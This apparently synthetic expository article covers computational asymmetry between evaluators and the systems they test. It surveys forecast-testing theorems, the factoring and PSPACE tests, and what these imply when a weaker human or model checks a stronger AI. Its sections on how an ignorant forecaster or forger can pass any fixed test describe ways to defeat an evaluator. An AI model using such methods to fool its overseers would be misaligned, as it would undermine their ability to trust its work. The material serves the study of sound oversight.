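# Computational asymmetry between evaluators and the systems they test

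## Evaluators, forgers and limits on computation

Computational asymmetry is a difference in computing power between an evaluator and the system being tested. Computer scientists, cryptographers and economists have studied how this difference affects what the evaluator can conclude when the system passes, in settings such as weather forecasting, internet security and the checking of mathematical proofs. The subject has a new use in AI, because people increasingly rely on AI systems whose work they could not redo themselves but must still decide whether to accept.

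Factoring is a simple example, because checking the factors takes far less computation than finding them. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number set as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Weis (2026) found them with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026 and printed both, each 135 digits long, in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the search at ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Multiplying the primes to check the answer takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 one-digit products by the schoolbook method, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, since the primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

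### Completeness and soundness

A test is a procedure that takes evidence and returns accept or reject. The evaluator is whoever runs the test and decides on the result. Writers on proof systems call it the verifier, and writers on debate call it the judge. A forger is a system that tries to pass without having the property being tested. Whether forgery is possible depends on how the evaluator words that property. Nobody can forge "these are the factors of RSA-896", because any two numbers above 1 with the right product are the factors. But if the property is "this system can factor large numbers", anyone who had kept the two primes since the number was generated could forge it easily.

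Completeness means that the test accepts genuine items with high probability, and soundness means that it rejects forgeries with high probability. An evaluator who checked only the last three digits of a product would have a test with perfect completeness but hardly any soundness. For example, 17 and 23 would pass as the factors of RSA-896, because their product is 391 and RSA-896 ends in 391. Multiplying in full gives both properties without error. Most tests in the literature allow some error, usually written ε.

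Work on forecasting uses the same pair of ideas under other names. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) ask how to tell a forecaster who knows the true chance of rain from one who is bluffing. A test is complete, or "passes the truth" in their terms, if it accepts with probability at least 1 − ε a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather "ignorantly passes" if the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. If some ignorant forecaster can do this, the test is manipulable, and passing it is no evidence of knowledge.

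### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists rate a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. Schoolbook multiplication takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding one switch doubles the work.

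The switches come from a problem named satisfiability, which 许 (2026) explains in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* using a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of all the switches obeys every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Yet anyone given a working setting can confirm it by reading the list once. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Whether all such problems can also be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

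PSPACE, a larger class, contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. One example is a game in which two players take turns setting the switches, one trying to satisfy all the rules and the other trying to break one. The problem is to decide whether the player trying to satisfy the rules has a winning strategy. It is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the game one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory. But nobody knows of a short proof for "yes", because a strategy has to include a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent.

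These definitions describe how computation grows with input size, which can mislead about any particular size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed for satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of switches. The company reported that it had verified the result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and outside experts then began their own examination. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis would not show that P equals NP. OpenAI's algorithm also brings no practical speed-up. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's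 memory could hold a larger input. Cryptographers made a similar distinction in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The computation needed for Anthropic's new quantum attack on one family of codes grows much more slowly with key size than anyone had expected, but at the key sizes in use the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks. An evaluator who relies on a forger's computational limits therefore has to consider the actual problem sizes as well as the complexity class.

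### One-way functions and hardness assumptions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but given the output for a randomly chosen input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large random primes is one candidate. Another is a cryptographic hash, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length.

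The word "random" matters in that definition. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed on its lattice work, posted the hash of the forthcoming paper's title. The hash seemed to commit Hoskinson to the title without revealing it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by guessing every plausible wording and hashing each guess. This worked because paper titles are predictable, not because the hash function had failed. An evaluator who wants to keep something secret from a capable forger faces the same danger that the forger will guess it.

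Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that some problem has no efficient algorithm. They trust an assumption more the longer it survives attack. Factoring shows how provisional this trust is. Shor's algorithm would factor efficiently on a quantum computer, but nobody has yet built one large enough to run it on real keys. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributed September's factoring of a 270-digit number on ordinary computers to well-organised computing capacity, not a new algorithm, and Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) still judged the 2,048-bit keys in common use to be out of reach. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying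 some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

Even if factoring turned out to be easy, multiplying the two primes would still be a valid check on a claimed factorization of RSA-896. However, an easy way to factor would threaten any test that relies on the forger being unable to do so. Statistical soundness holds against forgers with unlimited computing power, so no discovery about algorithms can undo it. Computational soundness holds only against forgers that run in polynomial time, usually under a hardness assumption, and it can be lost if that assumption fails.

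### Time, information and secrets

An evaluator can lack computing time or information. The first is computational asymmetry in the strict sense. As an example of the second, if a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, no amount of computing will show whether 30 per cent was the right figure. The evaluator needs results from more days.

Information is scarce in a different way when the right answer depends on somebody's opinion. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Each passage is correct if a competent human would judge it so, but having a person read the whole document for one training label would cost far too much. The paper models the human as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A database such as the web can also serve as the oracle. The evaluator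 is limited in both the computing steps it can take and the questions it can ask the oracle, and a method that saves on steps may still ask too many questions.

An evaluator may also know a secret that the forger does not, which can make up for having much less computing time. For example, an evaluator who cannot factor large numbers can still test whether a system can, by multiplying two random primes and giving the system only the product.

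An evaluator's secret can be as small as one random number. Suppose an evaluator wants to check a claimed factorization of RSA-896 without doing the full multiplication. It waits until the other side has named two factors of at most 135 digits each, then draws a ten-digit prime at random. It divides RSA-896 and both claimed factors by that prime and keeps the remainders. It then multiplies the two factors' remainders, divides the result by the prime, and checks that the new remainder equals that of RSA-896. The true factors always pass. The product of a false pair differs from RSA-896 by a non-zero number of at most 270 digits, which can have at most 29 different ten-digit prime factors. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so a false pair passes with a probability below one in 13 million. The check takes roughly a third of the work of multiplying in full, and repeating it with a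 second independently drawn prime squares that probability. Unlimited computing power does not help the forger, because no computation can predict which prime the evaluator will draw.

### Four cases of relative power

Theorists often start with a forger that has unlimited computing power, because a guarantee that holds against it holds against any system anyone could build. Interactive proofs give such a guarantee for every problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time verifier questions an untrusted prover over several rounds and can catch it lying, even if its computing power is unlimited.

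A more realistic forger has limited computing power, but still more than the evaluator. Chen and colleagues study a prover that runs in polynomial time and a verifier that runs much faster. Both may count as "efficient" even though their running times differ greatly. On an input of length n = 1,000,000, a prover that takes n³ steps needs 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second, while a verifier that takes n steps finishes in a millisecond. A person or a small model checking a large model's work is in roughly this position, since all AI systems run on finite hardware.

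The evaluator and forger may also be equally capable, as when one copy of a model grades another. The evaluator can then redo the work and compare results, though this saves no computation and both copies may make the same mistake. Much of cryptography assumes a looser equality, in which every party runs in polynomial time but some may be faster than others. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge weaker than both, calls for debaters of equal ability.

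Finally, the forger may have less computing power than the evaluator. An evaluator with enough time can run the forger, see what it would do and design a test for that behavior.

### Whether the test or the forger comes first

That last possibility requires the evaluator to know the forger before choosing the test. If the test is chosen first, the forger can be designed to pass it. Fortnow and Vohra restate a theorem that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003: for every forecast test that reaches a verdict in finite time and passes a forecaster who knows the truth, there is a randomised forecaster that can pass it without that knowledge.

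Fortnow and Vohra then reverse the order, starting with any one forecaster (a deterministic one, for simplicity) and building a test that catches it. The evaluator runs the forecaster in advance and writes down a sequence of wet and dry days, choosing for each day an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. The test rejects a forecaster only if exactly this sequence occurs and that forecaster gave it a probability below ε. If the sequence occurs, the targeted forecaster fails, because the probability it gave the sequence is at most (1/2)ⁿ after n days, which is below one in a thousand at ten days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails with probability below ε, because the test can reject it only when the sequence's true probability is below ε.

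The two results are consistent because the new test catches the forecaster it was made for, while by Sandroni's theorem some other forecaster can still pass it. Limits on computation determine which other forecasters can do so. Fortnow and Vohra extend the construction to a single test, fixed in advance, that catches every forecaster running within a given time t(n) once the sequence is long enough. The test itself takes longer than t(n) by a polynomial factor. An evaluator that must reveal its test first can therefore still catch time-limited forgers, provided it has more computing time than they do. Fortnow and Vohra also describe fast tests that a forger can pass only by solving a hard problem such as factoring, and the evaluator needs much less computing time to run these.

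Anyone who tests AI systems faces the same choice of whether to fix the test or the model first. A developer can train a model against questions that are already published, while an evaluator who designs questions after studying the finished model has the advantage. Random questions fall in between, since the evaluator can publish the method and draw the questions later. In the remainder check on RSA-896, the prime is likewise drawn later, because a forger who knew it beforehand could choose almost any first number and calculate a second to match.

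When a person or a weaker model examines a stronger AI system, the forger is bounded but stronger than the evaluator, and the central question for this subject is which of these results still hold. Soundness against an unlimited forger carries over, since it covers every weaker forger too. Completeness may not, because if the honest prover needs more computing power than any real system has, no real system could pass the test. Impossibility theorems such as Sandroni's may also fail to carry over, because the forger they prove to exist may need more time than any real forger has. A test that works only when the evaluator has more computing time than the forger is of no use in this setting.

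## How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

The impossibility theorems for forecast tests grew out of work on calibration, a common standard for judging weather forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if the announced chances match the frequencies that follow: about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast turn out wet, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. Suppose it rains every other day and three forecasters announce these chances:

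| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | | | |
| A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Forecasters A and B come from Foster and Hart (2023), and C follows an example in Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011). The calibration score is the squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with that forecast, averaged over the days. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. The two scores add up to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). B is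 perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. C is nearly as useful as A despite being slightly miscalibrated.

A tester could demand a low Brier score instead, but would not know how low a score is possible. If rain were an independent coin toss each day, a forecaster who knew this would announce 50 per cent every time and score 0.25, as B does. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic scoring rule. Such rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but they cannot show whether a single forecaster knows a process that the tester does not.

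### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, provided the forecaster randomises. Without randomisation, an opponent who controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent and keep it dry the rest of the time, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. A randomising forecaster picks each day's forecast at random, and the opponent has to choose that day's weather without knowing which forecast was picked.

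Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the original paper because the result "cannot be true". Hart's own short proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may itself be random. Each day the forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain and announce it, rounded to one of ten figures (5 per cent, 15 per cent, and so on up to 95). Rounding adds an error of at most 5 points, and over 1,000 days luck adds an expected error of at most 5 more, for a total of at most 10. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N.

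A real forecaster does not know the opponent's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this knowledge is unnecessary. The theorem applies to games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If one player has a good enough reply to each random strategy of the other, that player also has a single random strategy that is good enough against all of them. So some forecasting method keeps the expected error within 10 points over 1,000 days, whatever the weather.

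Adding further checks does not help the tester, although it can expose a particular ignorant forecaster. In weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days, a constant forecast of 50 per cent is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. The survey by Foster and Vohra describes a theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any countable list of rules for picking out days, some ignorant forecaster is calibrated on all of them in the long run. The list can include every rule a computer could apply. Replacing squared error with another measure does not help the tester either. Foster and Hart (2026) proved in *Proper Calibeating* that any method with guaranteed calibration is also calibrated under every bounded scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

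### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument from calibration to tests of any form. Let s be the weather on n days, written as zeros and ones, and let f be the n forecasts. A finite test is a function T(s, f) that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a probability law P governing the weather, let f^P(s) be the forecasts of someone who knows P and announces the correct chance each day, given the weather so far. The test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε if

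Pr_P[T(s, f^P(s)) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε for every law P.

The theorem states that for any such test there is a randomised forecasting method F, which uses no knowledge of P, with

Pr_F[T(s, f) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε for every sequence s.

The first probability is over the weather and the second is over the forecaster's own random draws.

The proof again uses a game, in which the forecaster wins 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing. The opponent, called Nature, chooses the sequence, possibly at random, so its strategy is a probability law P. A forecaster who knew P could announce its probabilities and would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes true forecasts at that rate. By the minimax theorem, one random method does as well against everything Nature could choose. Sandroni needed Ky Fan's extension of the theorem because forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes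 the game infinite. The extension has a continuity condition, which holds because the test's result is settled by a fixed day.

The ignorant forecaster passes because the tester has promised to pass anyone who tells the truth, whatever the truth is. Penalties do not change this. Suppose a test wrongly rejects a true expert at most 5 per cent of the time, and a contract offers a fee worth 2 with a penalty worth 20 for failing. A true expert expects to lose at most 1 in penalties, and so accepts. An ignorant forecaster faces practically the same 5 per cent risk in any weather, and accepts too. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves this for contracts in general. Its theorem also covers tests that have no fixed deadline and may reject at any time, as long as they use only the weather so far and the forecasts already made. Shmaya extended the result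 to tests that wait for an infinite record before giving a verdict.

All these results assume that the forecaster knows the test. Choosing a test at random does not protect the tester if the forecaster knows the odds, since a random mixture of tests is itself a test to which the theorem applies. Keeping the test secret does help, because Olszewski and Sandroni also showed that no single random method has a guaranteed chance of passing every test of this kind. But secrecy fails if the forecaster guesses the test.

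The minimax argument also places no limit on the forecaster's computation. It proves that a suitable mixture of strategies exists but doesn't show how to find it. A forecaster who announces chances in tenths for ten days must choose one of 11 figures after each of 1,023 possible histories, which gives 11^1023 strategies, a number with 1,066 digits. Some tests have a shortcut that lets the forecaster avoid searching through them all, but others, such as Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, do not.

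### A manipulation worked through

*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test with an easy shortcut. The forecaster gets a penalty point if it rains after a forecast below 1/2 or stays dry after a forecast of 1/2 or more, and a credit otherwise. After a minimum number of days N, the test rejects anyone whose penalties exceed credits by more than α per day. If N is large enough, a true expert is very unlikely to fail.

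The ignorant forecaster announces only 1/4 or 3/4 and keeps two running totals. R₀ is the number of dry days minus the number of wet days after forecasts of 3/4, or zero if that is negative. R₁ is the number of wet days minus the number of dry days after forecasts of 1/4, again with a minimum of zero. Each therefore records how badly one of the two forecasts has done. If R₀ is zero, the forecaster announces 3/4. Otherwise the forecaster announces 1/4 with probability R₀/(R₀ + R₁) and 3/4 with probability R₁/(R₀ + R₁), so the forecast with the worse record becomes less likely. Here is one possible run, with the totals as they stand each morning:

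| Day | R₀ | R₁ | Chance of announcing 1/4 | Announced | Weather | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | dry | penalty |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | rain | penalty |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | dry | penalty |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | dry | credit |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | rain | penalty |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | rain | credit |

On days 1, 2 and 5 the forecast was predictable and the weather contradicted it. The forecaster was also unlucky on day 3, and finished with four penalties and two credits, an excess of one third of a point per day. Over a longer run, the excess per day falls towards zero or below because randomising removes the opponent's advantage.

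Day 4 shows why. That morning, R₀² + R₁² is 4 + 1 = 5. If it rains, the sum becomes 8 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, for an average of 6. If it stays dry, the sum becomes 4 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3, which also averages 6, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The same calculation on any day shows that the expected sum rises by at most 1, so after n days it is at most n. The expected excess of penalties is therefore at most √(2n), or about 141 points after 10,000 days, which is 0.014 per day. Hu and Shmaya conclude that for any α above zero, the forecaster almost certainly passes if N is large enough. The method needs only a few counters and a source of random numbers.

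### Forecasts for histories that never happened

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a test can have any two of these three properties but not all three: it rarely rejects the truth, it judges forecasters only by the forecasts they have already made, and no ignorant forecaster can be confident of passing it. If the tester gives up the second property, the forecaster has to supply a complete theory before the first day, with a chance of rain for every possible history. For 30 days, that theory would contain more than a billion probabilities.

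*Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) proved that a test of complete theories can pass the true theory and still resist manipulation. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises, they are certain to fail on uncountably many weather sequences. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

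*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) removed that assumption with an explicit construction. The tester first fixes an infinite list of sequences such that every finite history begins at least one of them. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tester then groups the i-th sequence with all sequences that agree with it up to a certain day. The tester chooses a day late enough that the theory gives the group, without the i-th sequence itself, a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i). These probabilities add up to at most 1/2^k over the whole list. The theory fails if the actual weather is not on the list but falls in some group for every k. A true theory fails with probability zero. But for every k, any finite history can continue into one of the groups, and for any random mixture of theories there are sequences on which the chosen theory fails with probability one.

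Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) showed in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that an ignorant forecaster can very probably avoid rejection for any number of days chosen in advance, even when the test uses the forecaster's complete theory. A tester with a deadline therefore gains nothing from seeing it. Even with unlimited data, the sequences that expose the forecaster may be very improbable, because for any one probability law over sequences, the forecaster can arrange to pass on a set whose probability under that law is as close to 1 as desired.

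### Restricting what the weather can do

A tester may know enough to rule out some probability laws. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) begins by showing how a simple test fails when the tester rules out none. The tester fixes a benchmark law and passes a forecaster whose law gave the observed weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. The ignorant forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible ten-day sequences at random and announces the benchmark law with that sequence ruled out. This makes every other sequence slightly more probable than under the benchmark, so the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

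If everyone agrees that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, then each possible chance defines a permitted law. The tester can use the equally weighted average of these laws as a benchmark. This average is not a permitted law, because under it a wet spell makes further rain more likely. An ignorant forecaster has to name a single chance, and if the forecaster says 30 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent, the benchmark will eventually predict better. Pomatto proved that a restriction on the permitted laws makes testing possible exactly when some weighted average of them is far enough from every one of them.

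Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, note that finite tests can still be manipulated when the expert is restricted to exchangeable laws, under which the order of wet and dry days does not affect a sequence's probability. Any mixture of exchangeable laws is exchangeable, so the minimax argument still works. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, however, found a broad class of laws that allows a test an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough from the data to predict future frequencies sharply.

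Restricting the permitted laws means that an expert who knows the true law fails if that law is outside the permitted set. If the set is very narrow, the tester may not need an expert. For example, if every permitted law gives a fixed daily chance of rain, the tester could estimate that chance by counting wet days.

### Testing under a prior

*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) allows every law but gives the tester a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each law is. The tester makes forecasts from the prior and updates them as the weather comes in. To pass, an expert must eventually give the observed weather a higher probability than the tester's forecasts do. The sum of the squared differences between the expert's forecasts and the tester's must also grow without limit. Otherwise an ignorant forecaster could make risky forecasts until ahead and then copy the tester forever.

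An ignorant forecaster passes with probability zero under the prior. A true expert passes unless the tester's forecasts approach the true chances so quickly that the sum stays finite, and then the tester has little need of the expert. This protection is weaker than the one in Sandroni's theorem because it depends on the tester's beliefs and a true expert can fail under some laws. The tester also needs the whole infinite record to reach a verdict.

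### Comparing several experts

A tester can expose an ignorant forecaster by comparing its forecasts with another forecaster's. In the example with rain every other day, B's forecasts of 50 per cent look calibrated until the tester considers only the days when A forecast 100 per cent, all of which were wet. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart built a test on this idea in 2008. It checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes this test and that an ignorant one cannot manipulate it. They also describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares two experts, one of whom knows the true law, and identifies the informed one within a fixed time to any desired accuracy.

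These comparisons depend on an informed expert whose forecasts the ignorant one cannot predict. If the ignorant forecaster knows the rival's method, then that method and the comparison rule together form a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. The survey cites a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that if all the experts are ignorant, they can pass a test designed to pick out an expert who knows the truth, even without coordinating with each other.

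A tester gives up more by comparing experts when they make decisions instead of forecasts and the tester sees only what follows from the decision taken. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studied a decision-maker and a rival adviser who both care only about winning the comparison. If they choose at the same time, a test that averages a score over many rounds can identify the better informed of the two. But with two options to choose from, no such test can also secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already secures half.

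## Forecast tests that work when computation is limited

The ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may need an impossibly long time to calculate its forecasts. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Econometrica, 2009), Fortnow and Vohra used this limitation to build tests that ignorant forecasters with limited computing time cannot be sure of passing. Their diagonal test catches forecasters that have somewhat less computing time than the evaluator. Their factoring and PSPACE tests run in time proportional to the number of days and catch forecasters with far more computing time than the evaluator, as long as those forecasters cannot solve certain hard problems.

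### An evaluator with more time than the forecaster

The trap in the first section is a sequence of wet and dry days to which a single forecaster assigns low probability. The diagonal test extends this trap to every forecaster that runs within time t(n), so the evaluator needs one sequence to which they all assign low probability.

Fortnow and Vohra list the forecasting programs as F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, and give them turns in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each day the evaluator simulates the program whose turn it is and picks an outcome that the program gives a chance of at most one half. If the program randomises, the evaluator picks the outcome more likely to get a forecast below one half. After ten of its own turns, a program has given the sequence a probability of at most (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand, whatever it forecast on the other days. F₁ has its tenth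 turn on day 46 and F₁₀₀ on day 5,986. Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation because it builds something that conflicts with every item on a list by dealing with each item at its own place.

The diagonal test works only because the evaluator has more time than the forecasters. A forecaster with as much time as the evaluator could run the same simulations, work out the trap sequence and forecast it with certainty. It would always pass, because its forecasts would all be right if the weather followed the sequence, and the test would accept it if the weather did not. Because the evaluator has more time, the test needs no hardness assumption.

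### The factoring test

The factoring test needs much less computation because its evaluator only checks factorizations. The evaluator writes rain as 1 and dry as 0, then reads the first part of the record as a number m and the rest as a list of prime factors. The test accepts if the list is not the correct factorization of m. Otherwise, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual weather on the days that encode the factors, and the test rejects if the product is below ε.

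In a small version, the outcomes of the first seven days encode a number in binary, and the next two groups of four days encode its factors, the larger one first. In binary, 91 is 1011011, 13 is 1101 and 7 is 0111, so the record for 91 is 1011011 1101 0111. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent every day gives the last eight outcomes a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, and fails if ε is 0.05. A forecaster who recognises 91 after a week and factors it can give the right outcome a 90 per cent chance on each remaining day. The product is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the forecaster passes.

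A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails. Let p_m be the probability that the record begins with m, and q_m the probability that the factors of m follow if it does. An expert who announces the true chances gives the factors exactly q_m. If q_m is at least ε, the expert is safe. If q_m is below ε, the expert fails only when the factors appear, which happens with probability q_m. Over all numbers, the probability of failing is therefore

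Σ p_m q_m < ε, where the sum covers only those m with q_m < ε.

Suppose the weather in the small version is a fair coin toss each day. If the first week spells 91, the expert correctly gives its factors a probability of 1/256, and so fails one time in 256.

An ignorant forecaster must pass whatever the weather, including when the record encodes a number m followed by its factors. It therefore has to give the correct factors a probability of at least ε for every m. Anyone could use such a forecaster to factor m by showing it the weather that encodes m, asking for the next day's chance of rain, drawing that day's weather at random with that probability, and repeating until the end of the record. If ε is 0.05, each run has at least a 5 per cent chance of producing the factors, which can be checked by multiplication. Ninety runs have about a 99 per cent chance of finding them. A polynomial-time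 forecaster that could pass the test ignorantly would give a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, and nobody has published one for ordinary computers.

For a number the size of RSA-896, the record would take 1,792 days, with 896 for the number's binary digits and 448 for those of each prime. The evaluator would multiply the two factors and check that each is prime. A forecaster who didn't know the primes would have to search for them, as Weis did. Checking that a number is prime takes more than linear time, so Fortnow and Vohra lengthen the record with days that the test ignores, until the work is linear in the record's length. This padding doesn't reduce the evaluator's work.

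The argument so far allows any weather, even weather that encodes the factors of a number nobody could factor. Fortnow and Vohra also describe weather that a computer could easily generate by picking two large primes at random, multiplying them, and encoding the product followed by the primes. They state that any forecaster who passes the test on this weather can factor products of large primes on average, which would break many of the cryptographic systems then in use.

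### The PSPACE test

Fast factoring would let an ignorant forecaster pass the factoring test, so Fortnow and Vohra designed another test that demands the ability to solve every problem in PSPACE. It uses an interactive proof in which the verifier asks the prover random questions about a claim. The evaluator reads the weather as a transcript that contains a claim, the prover's answers and the verifier's questions. Each question is one of q numbers, where q is exponentially large. The test rejects only if all of these conditions hold:

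1. The verifier would accept the claim on this transcript.
2. The forecaster gave each question a probability of at most 1/√q.
3. The forecaster gave the prover's answers a combined probability of at most 1/n.

The second condition limits the test to transcripts whose questions were hard to predict, as truly random questions would be. A few unlucky questions could let a lying prover escape detection, but an expert who announces true chances and meets this condition will seldom see one. With a trillion possible questions, 100 rounds, ten unlucky questions in each round and a probability of at most 1/1,000,000 for each question, the chance that any unlucky question appears is at most 100 × 10 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. If none appears, at most one set of answers makes the verifier accept. If the expert correctly gave those answers a probability of 1/n or less, they will appear with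 at most that probability.

Now suppose the weather encodes an honest prover's answers to random questions about a true claim. The probabilities that the forecaster assigns to the questions add up to 1, so fewer than a million of the trillion questions can have a probability above one in a million. The first two conditions therefore almost always hold, and the forecaster has to give the correct answers a combined probability above 1/n to pass. Drawing answers at random from its forecasts would then convince the verifier about once in n attempts. If the claim were false, answers from any source would rarely convince the verifier. The forecaster and the verifier together could therefore solve any PSPACE problem in polynomial time, with a small chance of error.

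The PSPACE test rests on a weaker assumption than the factoring test, because a computer can factor numbers using polynomial memory. A fast factoring algorithm would break the factoring test but not necessarily the PSPACE test. However, to expose an ignorant forecaster on the PSPACE test, the weather has to include a prover's answers, which may be extremely hard to compute. The factoring test only needs weather that encodes two random primes and their product, which is easy to produce.

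### One test for every program

Hu and Shmaya dropped the time limit and allowed the forecaster to be any computer program, however slow. For any ε above zero they construct one computable test that accepts a true expert with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the law governing the weather. Yet for every program there is some weather, itself the output of a computable process, on which that program fails with probability above 1 − ε. (Their proof assumes that all probabilities are fractions, but they note that the results also hold for any numbers a computer can calculate.)

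Each program on the list gets its own trap sequence and a share of the allowed error ε: ε/2 for the first, ε/4 for the second, ε/8 for the third, and so on, for a total of ε. To choose a program's trap, the evaluator supposes that the weather follows that program's forecasts and picks a sequence that would then be very rare. With ε at 0.05, an 11-day trap is long enough for the first program and a 1,010-day trap for the thousandth.

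Some programs on the list never finish calculating a forecast. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, a limitation known as the halting problem, so an evaluator that waited for each program in turn might wait forever. Hu and Shmaya's evaluator gives each program a limited number of steps and returns to it later with a higher limit. When it finds a trap, it checks the record and rejects a forecaster who has already fallen into it, which may happen long after the mistake.

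This delay lets an evaluator with little computing power catch a forecaster with far more, because the forecaster has to commit to a forecast every day while the evaluator can take as long as it likes to examine old ones. In a polynomial-time version of the test, the evaluator on day n examines only records of up to √n days and spends at most √n steps on each. Hu and Shmaya note that the test can also run in linear time. If a rejection takes a million steps to work out, though, the polynomial-time version does not issue it until day 10¹², about 2.7 billion years after the first forecast.

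No such test can reach its verdict within a fixed number of days. If it did, a program could round all probabilities to a fine grid, search the finite number of strategies that remain, and find one that passes whatever the weather. The search may take far too long for any real computer, but Hu and Shmaya asked only whether a program could do it.

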